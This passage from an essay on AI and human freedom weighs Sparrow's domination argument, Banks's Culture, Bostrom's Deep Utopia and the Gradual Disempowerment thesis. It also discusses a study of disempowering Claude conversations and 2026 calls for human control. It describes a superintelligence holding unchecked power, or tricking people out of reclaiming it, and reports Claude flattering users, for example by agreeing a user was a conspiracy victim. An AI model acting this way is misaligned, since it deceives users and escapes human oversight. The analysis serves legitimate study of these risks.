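The prediction that people would pander to the machine is the least certain part of the argument. People who had lived under a kind machine for centuries might never think of flattering it. Wilde would have found that worse, but Sparrow's conclusion does not depend on anyone being afraid. If Samuel was right that a machine has no will, the master would be whoever gave it orders, and everyone else would be no freer.

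The argument shows that people would lose one kind of freedom, but not that they would be worse off. Sparrow accepts that we might sometimes be right to agree to become AI's pets, though only if the benefits were spectacular. The 1,400 extra years in Bostrom's calculation would seem to meet that standard for someone with a fatal illness, but the AI would become everyone else's master too.

### Whether people could bind it

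One reply is that people could keep the final say by deciding what they want and having the machine work out how to achieve it, as a parliament does with civil servants. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that whoever holds it must listen to people and give way if they remain unconvinced. A superintelligence might consult everybody before acting, but only because it chose to.

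A law alone would not help much. Laws restrain powerful people because enough other people are willing and able to enforce them. Machines might enforce the law against other machines, as Moravec proposed, but people would then need a way to tell whether the enforcers were honest.

Sparrow argues that people would be at the mercy of even a machine built never to want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if its design made it impossible for the machine to want this. He doubts that anyone could design a superintelligence this way, and wonders whether such a machine would count as an agent.

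His standard is rather strict. If engineers had proved that a machine could not form such a wish, calling it our master would make little more sense than saying that a bridge dominates us because it could drop us if it wanted to. Sparrow's other objection is better. A machine with permanently fixed goals would keep any mistake its makers had put in, and its idea of our interests might drift away from ours. If the makers leave a way to correct it, whoever is allowed to do so gains the power that the machine no longer has.

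An example from Pettit suggests how a superintelligence could hold power over people without dominating them. Bob holds the keys to Andrea's alcohol cupboard but does not dominate her, because she can always get them back on twenty-four hours' notice. A superintelligence would be in Bob's position if it gave up its powers whenever people asked through a procedure they controlled, and if it could not trick them out of asking. To meet these conditions, its makers would have to do more than make it kind. Nobody knows how to build such a system, but it does not seem impossible.

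Sparrow's argument also applies only to machines that people cannot stop. In July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute stopped Mythos 5 within an hour of the alert.

### Life in the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined probably the most attractive life yet described under well-meaning machines. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains the society in which he set many of his science-fiction novels. The Culture has thirty trillion people, scattered across the galaxy on ships and enormous artificial habitats. They live for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain, and can change sex over about a year. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull work, so nobody exploits people or machines, and human work is indistinguishable from a hobby.

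The Culture has no laws, and nothing is compulsory. Bad manners may lose you party invitations. If you commit murder, others offer you treatment and send a "slap-drone", a machine that follows you for the rest of your life to make sure you don't do it again. Anyone can call a referendum on any issue, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote.

People in the Culture face far less interference than people in almost any real society. The Culture also offers more freedom as capability than Wilde or the 1964 committee asked for, and offers it to everyone. Domination is harder to judge. Conscious machines called Minds run the ships and most of the habitats, and they generally carry out the results of referendums, with people acting "more as liaison officers". Banks writes that people on the ships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and that even the most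 arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

Culture citizens can leave, which is the best evidence that they are more than pets. When the Culture voted on whether to fight a war, the ships and habitats that lost the vote declared themselves neutral, and many of their people never came back. But someone who leaves for another civilisation loses the Culture's technology, and the Culture's agents supervise the move and may interfere later.

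*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, an essay in *The New Atlantis*, calls the Minds "artificial intelligences of almost infinite scope and power". If they stopped honouring the votes, nobody could make them start again. Banks expects them to behave well because they find the universe interesting and would think it mad and boring to fill it with copies of themselves. That gives them a reason not to destroy everything, but not obviously a reason to obey a referendum. The Culture resembles the realm of Berlin's liberal-minded despot, but with many likeable despots instead of one.

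### A solved world

Banks thought that people hate to feel useless, so he gave his citizens good works to do, or at least to admire, among less fortunate civilisations. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would happen if nobody had anything useful left to do. He assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and people enter a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", in which nobody needs their efforts for any practical purpose.

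Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts Bostrom's utopia with earlier ones, where problems remained but people handled them better. The Triple Revolution committee, for example, wanted people to have time to teach, but in Bostrom's world a machine would teach better. Hammerton (2024), in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, points out that AI could outdo you at almost anything, even pursuing your own personal enrichment.

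Many activities would keep their point even if machines did them better, because people value them for their own sake. People still run marathons, although cars are faster. But being needed is also one of the things a person can be, in Sen's sense, and a doctor or a parent might miss it badly. Capability could therefore grow enormously overall and still shrink in one respect that many people care about.

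Bostrom adds that human nature would become fully malleable, so people who felt useless could presumably have the feeling removed. This is a problem for the view that freedom means doing what you want, because under that view a slave who learns to want only what his master allows is perfectly free. It also matters who suggests the change and whether the person could refuse it. Bostrom assumes an answer to Sparrow's question when he supposes that people "govern it well", so *Deep Utopia* cannot be evidence that people would escape domination.

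### States and markets that need people

Another reply to Sparrow is that people already depend on powers they cannot control. An ordinary citizen cannot stop an army or set the price of bread, yet many people in rich democracies think of themselves as free. Markets are easier for a republican to explain, because nobody's will sets the price of bread, although a large employer may dominate its workers. Sparrow writes that the ultimate check on governments is the ability of citizens to overthrow them. A million citizens can do this even though one cannot, partly because the government needs some of them as soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

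Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this check without any machine seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also cannot run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

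Butler made a similar argument in 1863, when he predicted that machines would be kind to us because they needed us. Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to our own institutions and ask what happens when those institutions no longer need us.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. A general strike would threaten 80% of its income. Now suppose that AI companies replace most workers, and the government raises $400 billion, of which $20 billion comes from taxes on wages. It can afford much better pensions than before, but a strike would threaten only 5% of its income, even though nobody has lost the vote and no machine has disobeyed anyone.

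Competition drives the process, because managers know that a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that does not. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the money on lobbying and persuading the public, so protecting people through politics gets harder as their economic power declines. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI system with its makers' intentions would not be enough. People in general could lose control even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

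*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even food and land because machines outbid them. Relative disempowerment is compatible with a great deal of freedom as capability, and it might be quite pleasant. At first, officials and owners who no longer needed anyone's consent would hold unchecked power. Later, perhaps nobody would be in charge, and people might then have no master in Pettit's sense.

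### Would people let it happen?

An obvious objection is that technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. By their figures, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American national output for more than a century. The recent fall in labour's share of income is consistent with their argument but is much too small to show that people are losing control.

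They also seem to underestimate voting. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies fear losing their votes. Oil offers a rough test, because a government with enough oil needs little tax from its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found a great deal of oil, and it is still very democratic. Several Gulf monarchies have used oil money to give their citizens comfortable lives but very little say in government. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens for tax, but that people should not expect to gain them afterwards. The Gulf states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

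*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If millions of people lost their incomes while power stations and chip factories still employed human staff, some would strike and many would vote for limits. Progress might stop well before anyone became powerless. This objection is strongest against absolute disempowerment, because people who were getting richer every year would have much less reason to strike.

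The last step, from lost influence to extinction, is the most doubtful. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people's share of it fell to 2%, they would have twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues reply that land, energy and raw materials could become too expensive, which was also Joy's fear. But people could still keep enough land to live on unless they lost almost all their property and their votes.

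### Handing over beliefs and decisions

People may also give up control voluntarily, in small ways. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a conversation as disempowering if it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver is not disempowered. None of the three meanings of freedom matches this definition exactly, but the closest is Berlin's "positive" liberty, being one's own master.

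One version of Claude discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the ratings measured | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
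| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before sending them. Some who sent such messages later regretted it and said "it wasn't me". Flattery was more common, as when Claude agreed that a user was the victim of a conspiracy.

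Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that competition may reward systems for taking over from people. A company that trains its model to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different users may have been rating conversations, or people may have come to trust AI more.

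The rates are less exact than they look. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they probably missed many people who regretted something and never told Claude. On the other hand, they had no comparison with life without AI. People also take bad advice from friends and horoscopes, and an anxious person who asked Claude might otherwise have gotten worse advice from someone else.

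The study covers only conversations, in which the user can read a message before sending it. Personal agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, may send a message before the user has read it. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

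An agent gives ordinary people something like a private secretary, once a privilege of the rich, so it adds to freedom as capability. It need not dominate anybody, because the user can disconnect it. Disconnecting it gets harder once the agent handles the user's bills, appointments and letters and the user has forgotten how they work. The company that runs the agent can also change it without the user noticing. But the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much people have handed over, since someone who lets an agent book a haircut has not given up much.

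### Calls for human control in 2026

Pope Leo XIV worried about this kind of reliance before most of these agents existed. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he wrote that the ease of getting answers from AI can encourage "excessive reliance" and weaken people's own judgement, though he did not deny that the tools are useful.

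On 30 October Pope Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that machines are "tools, not persons", as Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports. He said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He also opposed giving AI systems legal personhood, because anyone they harmed would have to deal with a "faceless entity". Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* adds that a company could use its model's legal status to avoid blame. Weizenbaum had earlier made the same complaint, that nobody answers for what a computer decides.

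A month later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under the compact, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work.

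Neither man defined control. On paper, an officer who approves a target every 86 seconds is in control. Leo's word "informed" seems to rule this out, but someone would still have to decide how much time and information an officer needs, and how often users must overrule a system to show that they can. Kulveit and colleagues add the problem of competition. A manager may have the right to overrule a machine and still never do it, because her company would lose to competitors who let their machines decide. She would have real control only if a rule requiring human control also bound those competitors.

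It is also unclear which humans should have control. Burnham said that elected governments serving the public should shape the future of AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would satisfy the principle that humans must retain control, but everybody else would live under an unkind version of the master Sparrow describes.

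Leo came closer to Pettit's idea of freedom when he said that people must be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy for any harm. But he thought the institutions needed for this were missing, and called finding them the "most urgent" challenge, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*.

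"Always" may turn out to be the most demanding word in Burnham's principle. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Taken literally, the principle would forbid building such systems until that evidence exists. Burnham asked for international standards and more openness from the companies, but he did not ask them to stop.
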